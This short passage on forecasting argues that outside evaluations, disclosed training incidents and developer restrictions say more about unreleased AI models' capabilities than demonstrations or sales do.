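The best signs are those that would differ depending on whether the technology is nearly ready, such as a customer's log or a repeat order. Another demonstration from the developers would attract the most attention but hardly change the forecast, because everyone already expects one.

Sales and installations come too late to help forecast what unreleased models can do. More useful signs include test results from outside evaluators with access to the model, disclosures of incidents during training, and a developer's decision to restrict a system because of what it can do. The forecaster should also decide in advance how to interpret a lack of such reports, using an estimate of how often the developer would publish bad news.
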